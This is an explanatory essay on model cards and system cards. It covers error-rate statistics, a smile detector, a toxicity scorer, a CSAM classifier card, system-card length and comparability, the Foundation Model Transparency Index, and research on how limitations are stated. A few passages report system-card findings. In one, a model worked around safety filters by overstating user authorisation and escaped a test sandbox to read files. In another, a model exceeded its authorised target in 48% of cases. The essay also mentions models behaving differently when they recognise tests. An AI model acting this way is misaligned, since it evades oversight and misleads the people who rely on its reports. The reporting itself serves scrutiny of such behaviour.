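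Both statements are true because the two groups smile at different rates. Half of the young women are smiling but only 30% of the older men. Call that share p. The number of false positives is the false positive rate times the number of unsmiling people, and the number of true positives is one minus the false negative rate, times the number of smiling people. Dividing one by the other gives

FP/TP = [false positive rate / (1 − false negative rate)] × [(1 − p) / p].

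For the young women the last term is 1. For the older men it is 70/30, or about 2.3, which more than doubles the ratio of wrong "smiling" answers to right ones. If half of the older men had been smiling, with the same false positive and false negative rates, their false discovery rate would have been 9.0% instead of 18.8%. So most of the gap comes from how often these men smile, and only a little from the program reading their faces less accurately.

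The formula also shows that some fairness criteria conflict. When p differs between two groups, a program with equal false negative rates and equal, non-zero false positive rates must have unequal false discovery rates. Retraining cannot remove this conflict unless it eliminates false positives. A developer therefore has to decide which error rates to equalise, and readers cannot see that decision if the card reports only one rate.

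The false negative rates look like a clearer case of unequal treatment, at 13.3% for older men and 6.0% for young women. But the figure for older men rests on 30 smiling faces, of which the program missed four. One more miss would have made it 16.7%, and one fewer 10%. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, whose endpoints for an observed rate r among n cases are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

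With r = 4/30 and n = 30, the interval for older men runs from about 5% to 30%. For the young women, who supplied 500 smiles, it runs from about 4% to 8%. The true rate for older men could therefore be the same as for young women, or several times higher. To estimate it to within about three percentage points, the developer would need roughly 500 smiling older men, and at this rate of smiling would have to photograph more than 1,600 older men to get them.

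It seems better to report the error rate for such a small group with its confidence interval than to leave the group out. A buyer with many older customers then learns that there may be a problem and that the developer has barely tested for it.

### The smile detector and the toxicity scorer

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards. One describes a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018 and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing photographs to blind people. Detecting emotions is out of scope, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked.

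At the chosen threshold the four error rates lie between 4% and 14%. The card gives 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by bootstrapping, that is, by drawing many random samples from their test results and measuring how much the rates varied. Men overall had a higher false negative rate than women, so the program missed more of their smiles. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups, so a larger share of the smiles it reported for them were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the program may not suit a diverse audience, and that it works best where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there is none, as in an app that picks out "fun moments". They also suggest further training on pictures of older men. A blind person using the program can't check by eye whether someone is smiling, so for photographs of older men the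 figures cast some doubt on this intended use.

The card's most serious gap is the lack of results by skin type. It lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors but reports results only for gender and age, each with two categories that annotators assigned by appearance. CelebA has no skin-type labels, so the card has no error rate for darker-skinned women, the group for which all three products tested in *Gender Shades* had the highest error rates. The card states this limitation and cites that study. It would be unfair to expect a demonstration card to come with a new test set like the one Buolamwini and Gebru made, but a company selling such a program would have less of an excuse.

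Other parts are weak as well. The training and test photographs both come from CelebA, so the results are little evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary snapshots. The ethics section states only that the faces belong to public figures and that nobody inferred new information about them. The explanation of the false discovery rate, read literally, describes a share of the "not smiling" answers, when it should describe a share of the "smiling" ones. If specialists can make this mistake in an example meant to guide others, a buyer without statistical training will probably need more than a definition to understand the measure.

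The other card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity, which roughly means being rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed it in 2017 for Perspective API, a service for websites. The program is meant to help human moderators and give commenters feedback. Fully automatic moderation and judgements about particular individuals are out of scope.

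The team tested it on artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. Real comments would have been a poor test because a disproportionate share of those that mention certain groups are abusive, so a program that had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity could still score well. With templates, every term appears in both harmless and toxic sentences.

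The card uses a measure called pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a program raised the scores of all comments containing "gay" by the same amount, AUC within that group would not change, because the order of the comments would stay the same. Pinned AUC would fall, because it mixes the group's comments with comments about other groups, and harmless comments about gay people would then rank above toxic comments about others.

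By this measure the program's first version did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". The fifth version did much better, after Jigsaw's team had worked on the bias. The two sets of results are a good reason to write a new card with each release. They are weaker evidence that cards lead to improvements, since users had already noticed the problem and the team had dealt with it. Mitchell and colleagues claim only that routine cards might have helped the team find the problem sooner.

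A website that wants to use the program cannot inspect the training data, which are proprietary, and according to the card, the test sentences cover only a narrow range of comments. Pinned AUC is also calculated without a threshold, so it doesn't show how many harmless comments by gay users would score above the threshold a moderator must choose.

### FactSheets and the Hugging Face template

Unlike a model card, IBM's FactSheets describe an AI product, which may contain more than one model. According to McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, FactSheets cover the product's use, performance and security. Model cards have no separate section for security.

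Hugging Face's website for sharing models and datasets hosted nearly 10,000 models of one common type in 2021. That was far too many for its staff to document, so the company relies on templates. McMillan-Major and colleagues describe its template for datasets and a related one for models entered in GEM, a shared benchmark for programs that generate text. The GEM model card focuses on social impact, evaluation and whether others can reproduce the results.

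Every section in the Hugging Face template starts with "More Information Needed", to encourage the uploader or anyone else to fill it in. Anyone can also correct a card later, which is an advantage over a published paper. But the person who uploads a dataset often didn't make it and may not know the answers, and the placeholder makes it easy to publish a mostly blank card.

McMillan-Major and colleagues also name risks of templates like theirs. An out-of-date card can lead people to make bad decisions, and compulsory paperwork burdens inexperienced or poorly funded researchers most. The most serious risk is that developers may describe a known harm and treat the description as a justification, without trying to reduce the harm.

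### A classifier for images of child sexual abuse

In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer of such a classifier had published one before. (ROOST makes free online-safety software and was a launch partner for the classifier.)

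Websites catch known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have verified. Classifiers are used to find new images, which have no fingerprint on file. Several researchers had called for model cards in this field earlier in the year. Their Tech Policy Press article, *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, explains that some developers train classifiers on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second method can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. Buyers who don't know which method a product uses can't predict what it will miss.

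Documentation also matters more here than for most models because outsiders can hardly check the product themselves. In most countries it is a crime to possess the images that an audit like *Gender Shades* would need.

OpenAI's (2026) model card for its program that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has separate sections on offline evaluation, performance by demographic group, online evaluation, tests by partners, intended uses and known limitations. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children helped OpenAI train and test the program on restricted material from past cases. For the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the program with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the main result. OpenAI estimated that the new program would flag 48% fewer images while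 finding about as many abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse.

These are one finding, because if the number of correct flags stays the same while the total falls to 52% of what it was, the share of flags that are correct must rise by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The finding is still valuable because people have to look at the flagged images, and the work can damage their mental health. But that share could have doubled from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, and the comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

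The early partners measured different things, so their results are not comparable with each other:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the program's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a statement about false discoveries.
- SafetyKit found that the program detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which means a false negative rate of 10% for that kind of image.
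- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

ROOST also credits the card with explaining why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be very different on real uploads than on a test set. As with the older men who seldom smiled, precision is low because the thing being detected is rare, and abusive uploads can be far rarer. A classifier might catch 90% of abusive images and wrongly flag one harmless image in 1,000. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, 900 of its 901 flags would be correct. On a website where 100 of ten million uploads are abusive, it would catch 90 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless images, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. A company that relied on the test set alone to decide how many reviewers it needed would have far too few.

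*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The false negative rate was therefore 38.7% for Black-tagged images and between 9.7% and 15.5% for the others, which is a clear failure of equality of opportunity. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the group was very small. Even with only about 100 Black-tagged images, the 95% interval for the share flagged would run from roughly 52% to 70%, still below the other groups' rates. If the test images resemble those found in practice, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

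Rodriguez and colleagues have some stake in the matter, since they include Mitchell, who led the original model-card proposal, and Camille François of ROOST, but they make a specific case for the card. An organisation that knows the trade-off between missed images and false alarms can choose a sensible threshold and decide when a person should review a case. Developers can see what to improve, and funders can see where research is most needed. OpenAI's competitors have published no cards, and their classifiers may do as badly or worse for Black children, so we cannot conclude that OpenAI's is worse than theirs.

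The card is also some evidence that a company will disclose an embarrassing limitation. Rodriguez and colleagues write that fear of criticism, and even of liability, holds other developers back. OpenAI took that risk, but it provides the classifier free to organisations it has vetted, so it did not lose any sales by disclosing the limitation.

OpenAI had not tested the program on video, and ROOST notes that performance was also weaker for images of the youngest children. Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate the causes of the racial gap and to show improvement. They also object to the categories, because an image classifier responds to physical appearance, which US racial labels do not measure. Results by skin type might help to separate poor performance on darker skin from the effects of other differences between the images. Comparing products would require a shared test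 by an independent body with lawful access to the material. The card calls for one, and ROOST has begun its own research into how accurate the various detection tools are.

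## System cards for general-purpose models

A model card suits OpenAI's abuse-image classifier because the classifier does one job. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text in reply to what users type, and people use it to fix software, translate letters and ask about a rash. It is a general-purpose model, meaning people can use it for many tasks its developer did not specify. This range of uses makes several sections of a model card hard to fill in.

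The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its intended uses, because there are too many and customers keep finding more. Companies mostly rely instead on usage policies, which forbid uses the company considers harmful. In the original template, an out-of-scope use could be one that the model was likely to do badly, such as reading very short texts. A usage policy doesn't cover such weaknesses, so a travel agency that is allowed to use a model to answer customers in Swahili can't learn from the policy how good the model's Swahili is.

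The relevant groups are just as open-ended. For a face classifier, they are the people in the photographs, but for a language model they could be the people who ask the questions, the people the answers describe, or anyone affected by a decision that relies on those answers. Few developers can test every combination of groups even for faces, and each extra task or language multiplies the number. Many tasks, such as writing a speech, also have no single right answer, so there is no agreed way to count false positives and false negatives as a developer would for a smile detector.

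A model's behaviour also depends on the product built around it. Most products add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Many also add filters that block certain requests, or tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in multi-message test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time (plus or minus 14 points) without a system prompt. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, which supplies a default system prompt, the rate was 94% (plus or minus 7). A start-up that built a counselling app on the model without writing safety instructions should expect a rate closer to 60%.

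### From two pages to two hundred

A system card is a developer's report on the capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards of a general-purpose model or product. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and system cards have grown quickly since. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an explainer on an anonymous website, notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported more than 5,000 hours of adversarial testing by over 400 outside experts. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long by June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. xAI was the last big American developer to publish an extensive card, releasing its first in August 2026 for Grok 4.6.

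Developers use different names for these documents. Google DeepMind still publishes "model cards" for its general-purpose models, and its *Model cards* page describes them as "simple, structured overviews". The company publishes most of its risk testing in separate, much longer reports.

### Three current documents and the original template

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 dates from 1 September 2026 and has just over 210 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' online index *Model Cards*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and has more than 90 pages. The table shows where each document covers a given subject.

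| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | p. 11 | p. 6 | No heading in pp. 1–92 |
| Intended or permitted uses | p. 12 | No heading in pp. 1–70 | No heading in pp. 1–92 |
| Bias between demographic groups | pp. 72–74 | No heading in pp. 1–70 | No heading in pp. 1–92 |
| Dangerous capabilities | pp. 14–52 | From p. 71 | pp. 21–54 |
| Misaligned behaviour and loss of control | pp. 90–138 | pp. 20–70 | From p. 63 |
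| Safeguards against misuse | pp. 52–58, 81–89 | pp. 13–16 | pp. 9–12, 55–62 |

Anthropic's card covers intended use in one sentence, which refers readers to the company's Usage Policy for prohibited uses and for conditions on high-risk ones. Google covers intended use in its shorter model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more detail than earlier cards on training data, distribution and intended uses, which was intended to help developers who build on the model. But these cards can also lack detail. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released a card for a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, and the card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses. A general model's card is probably a poor guide to the mistakes a robot might make.

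System cards describe training data briefly, and the descriptions rarely change. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists information from the public internet, OpenAI's partners, and its users and trainers. The equivalent passage for GPT-5.6 (2026) opens with the same words. None of these passages gives the share of each group in the data, which was the minimum under the original template. OpenAI describes the types and quantities of data in a separate document, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it wrote for the European Union's AI Act.

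Anthropic's evidence on demographic bias comes from a public test called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one question, a book club has two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the model must say which was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the younger organiser could not remember people's names, so the right answer becomes the 22-year-old. Mythos 5.1 got 100% of the ambiguous questions right and 89.9% of the questions that included the missing information. Anthropic also reports a bias score, which is zero if the model's errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. The score was 0.03% for the ambiguous questions and −0.91% for the others.

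These are good results on a fairly weak test. The score pools questions about age, race, gender, disability and social class. If a model's errors leaned five points towards stereotypes about age and five points away from stereotypes about race, with equally many questions on each, the pooled score would be zero. *Gender Shades* showed that a single accuracy figure can hide differences between groups in the same way. The test also measures bias in the model's answers about characters in a story, and doesn't give error rates for different groups of users. The closest substitutes are two pages of multilingual tests in Anthropic's card and OpenAI's separate safety results for users under 18.

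Compared with the original template, the discussion of bias has shrunk mainly as a share of the document. Anthropic's is about as long as an entire model card was meant to be. But the breakdown of results by group, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted most, has largely disappeared.

Much of the new space covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or speed up AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. These questions are becoming more prominent. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the risk assessment moved from the tenth section of OpenAI's September card to the second section of the card for the model's successor,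 GPT-6.2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Misaligned behaviour takes up even more room, with 49 pages in Anthropic's card and 51 in OpenAI's. A model is misaligned when it pursues something its developer or user did not want, for example by deceiving the user or getting round a restriction. More than half of OpenAI's 51 pages cover whether people and software can detect such behaviour by monitoring the model. Anthropic's card also has 27 pages on model welfare, which concerns whether the model might have interests of its own.

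Companies can be quite candid about failures of this kind. Anthropic reports that while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". According to the card, the filter incidents and some related ones occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored replies. Readers need the total number of monitored replies to interpret this rate, since 0.01% of 100 million replies would be 10,000.

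OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows how a good test result can seem more conclusive than it is. In one test with difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publication, OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, which matters because a model may pass a test simply because it was trained on similar cases.

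All three companies also report tests by outsiders. OpenAI's card, for instance, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These tests are closer to an audit than anything in the original template. But developers still do most of the testing themselves, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own card, and they write the cards.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

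The index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, scores developers of general-purpose models (also called foundation models) on how much they make public. Its basic method has changed little. The researchers define 100 indicators worth one point each, gather what a company has disclosed, score it, and let the company respond. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and what happens after release.

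The scoring is strict about specifics. For one indicator, companies must disclose the five largest sources of data from their own users that they used to build the model. Google gave a general description of its training data and scored zero, according to the *Google Transparency Report* on the index's website.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
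| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies scored lowest on training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and the economic effects of that use.

The averages are a poor guide to the trend. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to disclose information they had not previously published. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, two of which tied for last place. But some of the 2025 fall reflects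 companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the top two places to the bottom two.

A high score means only that a company has published the information. Describing the training data counts as much as naming the program that collects web pages, and no point depends on whether the model is safe or fair. Scores also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose reports the researchers had to compile. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although all three let outsiders download their models.

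Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, possibly because business customers ask for this information, though Wan and colleagues did not test that explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

The index predates the three documents compared above. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 among the models scored, and their makers have since replaced them all. Partnership on AI's newer *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looked at 13 developers and found uneven progress in making public the effects of models after release. It also warns that companies increasingly share such information only in private. According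 to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

### Why two cards are hard to compare

In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare 22 model and system cards, as a buyer choosing between models might, and found that the companies often test different things. Some cards report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions of it, different selections of tasks, or different tools. They may also set their models to different levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how long a model works on a problem before it answers.

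Suppose two companies test equally good models, each with a 55% chance of solving any task in a benchmark on a single attempt. If the first company allows one attempt per task, it will report a score of about 55%. If the second allows two and counts a task as solved if either succeeds, it will report 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. A buyer who sees only the scores would think the second company's model was far better.

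OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and its predecessor 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Comparing these scores with a rival's requires knowing how long the rival's model worked. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gave more detail by plotting scores at different levels of effort. This makes it easier to compare models from the same company, but one company's "high" setting may not match another's.

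Tables within a single card can also mix results obtained under different conditions. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from what those companies or public leaderboards have published. It also chooses for each test whether to evaluate Fable or Mythos, which are the same trained model, though Fable has stricter filters on biology and cybersecurity. An ordinary customer can therefore learn little from a Mythos cybersecurity score about which requests Fable will carry out. Anthropic also warns that results for its older models differ from those in its previous cards because it has updated the tests.

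Other problems would remain even if every company used the same settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, so neither leaves room to measure improvement in later models. Campsie and colleagues point out that scores on harder replacement tests cannot be compared with earlier models' scores. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a score reflects questions the model had already seen.

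### Whether longer cards inform better

The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, which would take around two hours to read at 250 words a minute. People disagree about whether that much text helps anyone.

The best argument for long cards is that a model's behaviour depends on conditions, which take space to describe. A two-page card would probably have given one figure for conversations about self-harm. If that figure had been 94%, it would have badly misled the counselling start-up. Detail also makes a card easier to prove wrong. The AI Downside, otherwise critical of these documents, argues that a specific, dated claim about testing could embarrass the company if it proved false, whereas a general promise to take safety seriously could not. Ordinary readers can benefit without opening the card if specialists read it for them.

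Those specialists do not read everything, however. Mowshowitz, who writes sometimes book-length analyses of these cards, observes that much of the material in the cards has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and otherwise looks as expected. He skips what he can of it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of Anthropic's November card, again concentrates on what is new. That is sensible for someone who has read all the earlier cards, but a hospital buying its first model needs the parts that haven't changed.

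Length also makes mistakes harder to spot. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections where the label "Mythos" should have been "Fable". The two products differ mainly in their filters, so the error could have confused a buyer. To its credit, the company listed its corrections at the front.

The Transparency Index is further evidence that a long card is not necessarily a transparent one. Anthropic and OpenAI, which write some of the longest cards, scored well below IBM in 2025 because the index gives heavy weight to data, computing power and use after release. A company can add 50 pages on misaligned behaviour without disclosing more about where its training data came from.

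Companies already provide short summaries of their long system cards, but these can leave out important results. OpenAI's separate *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but the overview doesn't report how often the new model still fails. Anthropic's September card opens with a four-page summary, which mentions that the system prompt on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests but omits the drop from 94% to 60% in conversations about self-harm. That result first appears on page 67.

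## How a document states limits, and what readers take from it

The case for documentation assumes that makers can state limits in a way that readers understand. For this to happen, readers have to find the statement, and it has to give them something to act on, which many statements about limits don't do.

### Five kinds of limitation statement

| Kind | Example | What a reader can do about it |
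|---|---|---|
| Measured weakness | OpenAI's abuse-image classifier flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black | Lower the threshold, or have people review more images |
| Gap in coverage | Only 1.57% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild are aged 20 or under | Find other photographs before building a product for schools |
| Untested condition | OpenAI had not tested its classifier on video | Keep existing tools for video |
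| Out-of-scope use | Jigsaw's toxicity scorer is not for fully automated moderation | Employ a moderator |
| General disclaimer | Microsoft's face software "may not always be 100% precise" | Nothing in particular |

A dataset has a gap in coverage when it contains few or no examples of some group or condition. This differs from an untested condition, for which nobody has measured the model's performance. The two often occur together, but a gap may turn out to be harmless. A model trained on few young faces might still recognise them well, and only a test would show whether it does.

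A simple test of a limitation statement is whether it could change a reader's decision. Financial reporting has a similar standard, under which information is "material" if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026, *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*).

The warning "This model may inherit the biases of its base model" is true of every model that a developer has adapted from a more general one (the base model), so it doesn't help a buyer choose between two adapted models. It also doesn't identify who might be worse off, in what way or by how much. An ethics specialist interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) called statements like this a "cop-out". An informative warning would be something like "The base model often rates harmless comments containing the word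 'gay' as toxic, and we have not retested this".

"Not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", an example from Mitchell and colleagues, is much better. A firm can use it to rule out the model for sorting short social-media posts and to keep considering it for contracts. But a firm whose typical email is 90 tokens long can't tell whether accuracy falls slightly or collapses below the limit, or whether the developer measured this at all. The developer could answer both questions by reporting error rates for three or four lengths of text.

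### Limits that are unknown, inherited or out of date

Sometimes the maker cannot know a limit, as with the smile detector whose test photographs had no skin-type labels. Mitchell and colleagues noted this gap on the card and described the labels a better test set would have, including camera and lighting details. A buyer could use this description to commission a test. If the card had not mentioned skin type, the buyer might have assumed there was no problem.

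Researchers disagree about how far to go in stating limits. One researcher interviewed for *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) wanted authors to make every "I don't know" explicit. Another objected that speculative warnings can do harm, citing untested health advice to pregnant women that lasted for decades. This is a fair objection to guesswork, but it is weaker when the maker gives a reason for the suspicion and makes clear that the condition is untested rather than a known weakness.

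Readers can also miss a limit when someone fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and publishes the result under a new name. The model that Crisan and colleagues used is a typical case. Developers compressed a general language model into a smaller one called DistilBERT, then fine-tuned it to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The information was split between the cards for DistilBERT and the fine-tuned version, so anyone who read only the second card would miss part of it.

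Copying the old limits onto the new card is only a partial solution. Fine-tuning on short messages might fix a weakness on short texts, and the copied warning would then put off users for no reason. Fine-tuning might also create a weakness that the original developer could not have foreseen. The republisher is in the best position to check, so the most useful card would list each inherited limit and whether anyone has retested it, although this is a lot to ask of a hobbyist.

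The product around a model can remove a limit or make it worse. The default instructions on claude.ai, for instance, greatly improved the model's responses in Anthropic's test conversations about self-harm. But a website that automatically deletes every comment above some toxicity score will delete harmless comments that a moderator might have kept. Adding a person does not always help, though. In an experiment described below, people who saw a program's wrong answers identified some birds less accurately than people who had no program. A model's maker can't test every product, so deployers have to test the rest, but the maker can report how the model performs alone and exactly which set-up produced each result.

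Documents also go out of date. A website that judged Jigsaw's toxicity scorer by its first version's results would have rejected the fifth version for a bias that Jigsaw had largely dealt with. A stated limit therefore needs a version number and a date, which writers often omit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, reports that only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the evaluation date. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated which mode was used. A clinician may then hear that language models "fail at ECG interpretation" (reading heart traces), when the researchers tested only one model in one configuration. The audit covered research papers, but an undated model card would mislead readers in the same way.

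### REAL ML, a method for finding and wording limits

REAL ML is a set of exercises that help machine-learning researchers write about the limitations of their own papers. Smith and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, define a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings. Much of the method would also suit a company writing a model card. It has four stages:

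1. Sources (about 15 minutes). The researcher lists constraints that were unavoidable, such as a lack of computing power, things that went wrong, and decisions the team made. A table of decisions, from the choice of dataset to the make-up of the team, serves as a prompt.
2. Recognising (30 minutes). The researcher writes down each limitation with its source and type. There are seven types: fidelity to the real problem, generalisability, robustness to small changes, reproducibility, resource requirements, tensions between values such as accuracy and simplicity, and vulnerability to mistakes and misuse.
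3. Exploring (10 minutes for each limitation). The researcher considers what the team could have done instead, and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and the people affected need to know.
4. Articulating (25 minutes). The researcher drafts the text. If space is short, the limitations that most threaten the findings take priority. The researcher also marks any speculation as such.

In one worked example, a team paid crowdworkers to label comments from a social-media platform as toxic or not. The labels are subjective and may not match what the platform's users think. The source of this limitation is a decision by the team, and its type is generalisability. The team could have asked the users instead, or given the crowdworkers more detailed instructions. Readers need to know that the findings hold only for these workers' idea of toxicity. Unlike "the labels may contain noise",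 this passes the test of whether a reader could decide differently, because a website with a very different community could decide to collect its own labels.

Smith and colleagues developed the exercises with 30 researchers. Twenty of them, all in machine learning, tried successive versions on papers they had already made public, in interviews of about 50 minutes. Six experts in related fields, such as psychology and research ethics, then criticised the exercises. Finally, four more machine-learning researchers used a near-final version without help on papers they were still writing.

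In the interviews, researchers who saw the list of limitation types first stuck too closely to its examples, so the exercises now begin with sources of limitations. The interviews also suggest that experience is not enough to give researchers a broad view of limitations. Two people with more than five years in the field said they had no trouble recognising limitations, but defined them only in narrow terms such as "lack of generalizability".

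There is much less evidence on whether the method works. All four people in the final group agreed that they felt better prepared to write about the limitations of their work. But they came from the research team's own institutions or were close collaborators, and feeling prepared does not show that they would write well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a proper evaluation. They also did not test whether readers understood the resulting text any better. More than half of the participants touched on a fear that disclosing limitations would get their papers rejected, and a worksheet can do little to address that fear.

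### What analysts made of a model card

Crisan and colleagues studied people who use machine-learning models at work without formal machine-learning training. They first interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics, who all doubted that these users would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. The researchers then asked 20 analysts from finance, insurance, education and other industries to think aloud while exploring the card for a fine-tuned DistilBERT model.

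Almost half of the analysts could not work out that the model sorted sentences into positive and negative. Four thought it was a general text classifier and could not predict its outputs, and one thought the training dataset was the model. Three of those who got it right weren't confident in their answer. Readers who don't know what a model does are unlikely to understand its limits.

Familiar words also caused confusion. One analyst read "bias" as a technical term for a kind of statistical error unrelated to discrimination. Another agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how to tell which uses were unintended. A third would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds of searching for information. In that time, a reader could barely get through the title page and table of contents of a modern system card.

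The researchers' alternative was an interactive card with a plain summary of the model's task, charts of its accuracy for groups defined by race, gender and other characteristics, and a warning when a group was very small. Users could type in their own sentences, see how the model rated them, and record any disagreement. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

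The study's design may explain some of this enthusiasm, because the analysts always saw the ordinary card first and the researchers demonstrated the interactive one. Many of the features that helped, such as the summary, the definitions and the warnings, would also work on a static page. The interactive card did little to help the analysts consider ethical questions. It offered ready-made sentences on sensitive subjects, but only four analysts thought these could stimulate discussion, and most preferred to try their own.

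Short documents also did well in a larger study, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which compared a short card with a full report on the risks and benefits of an AI system. The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant used the card for one of two imaginary supermarket systems and the report for the other. One system let customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. The participants then wrote an email for or against the system, and two of the researchers, who did not know which document the writer had used, rated it from 1 to 5.

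| Group | Rating with report | Rating with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
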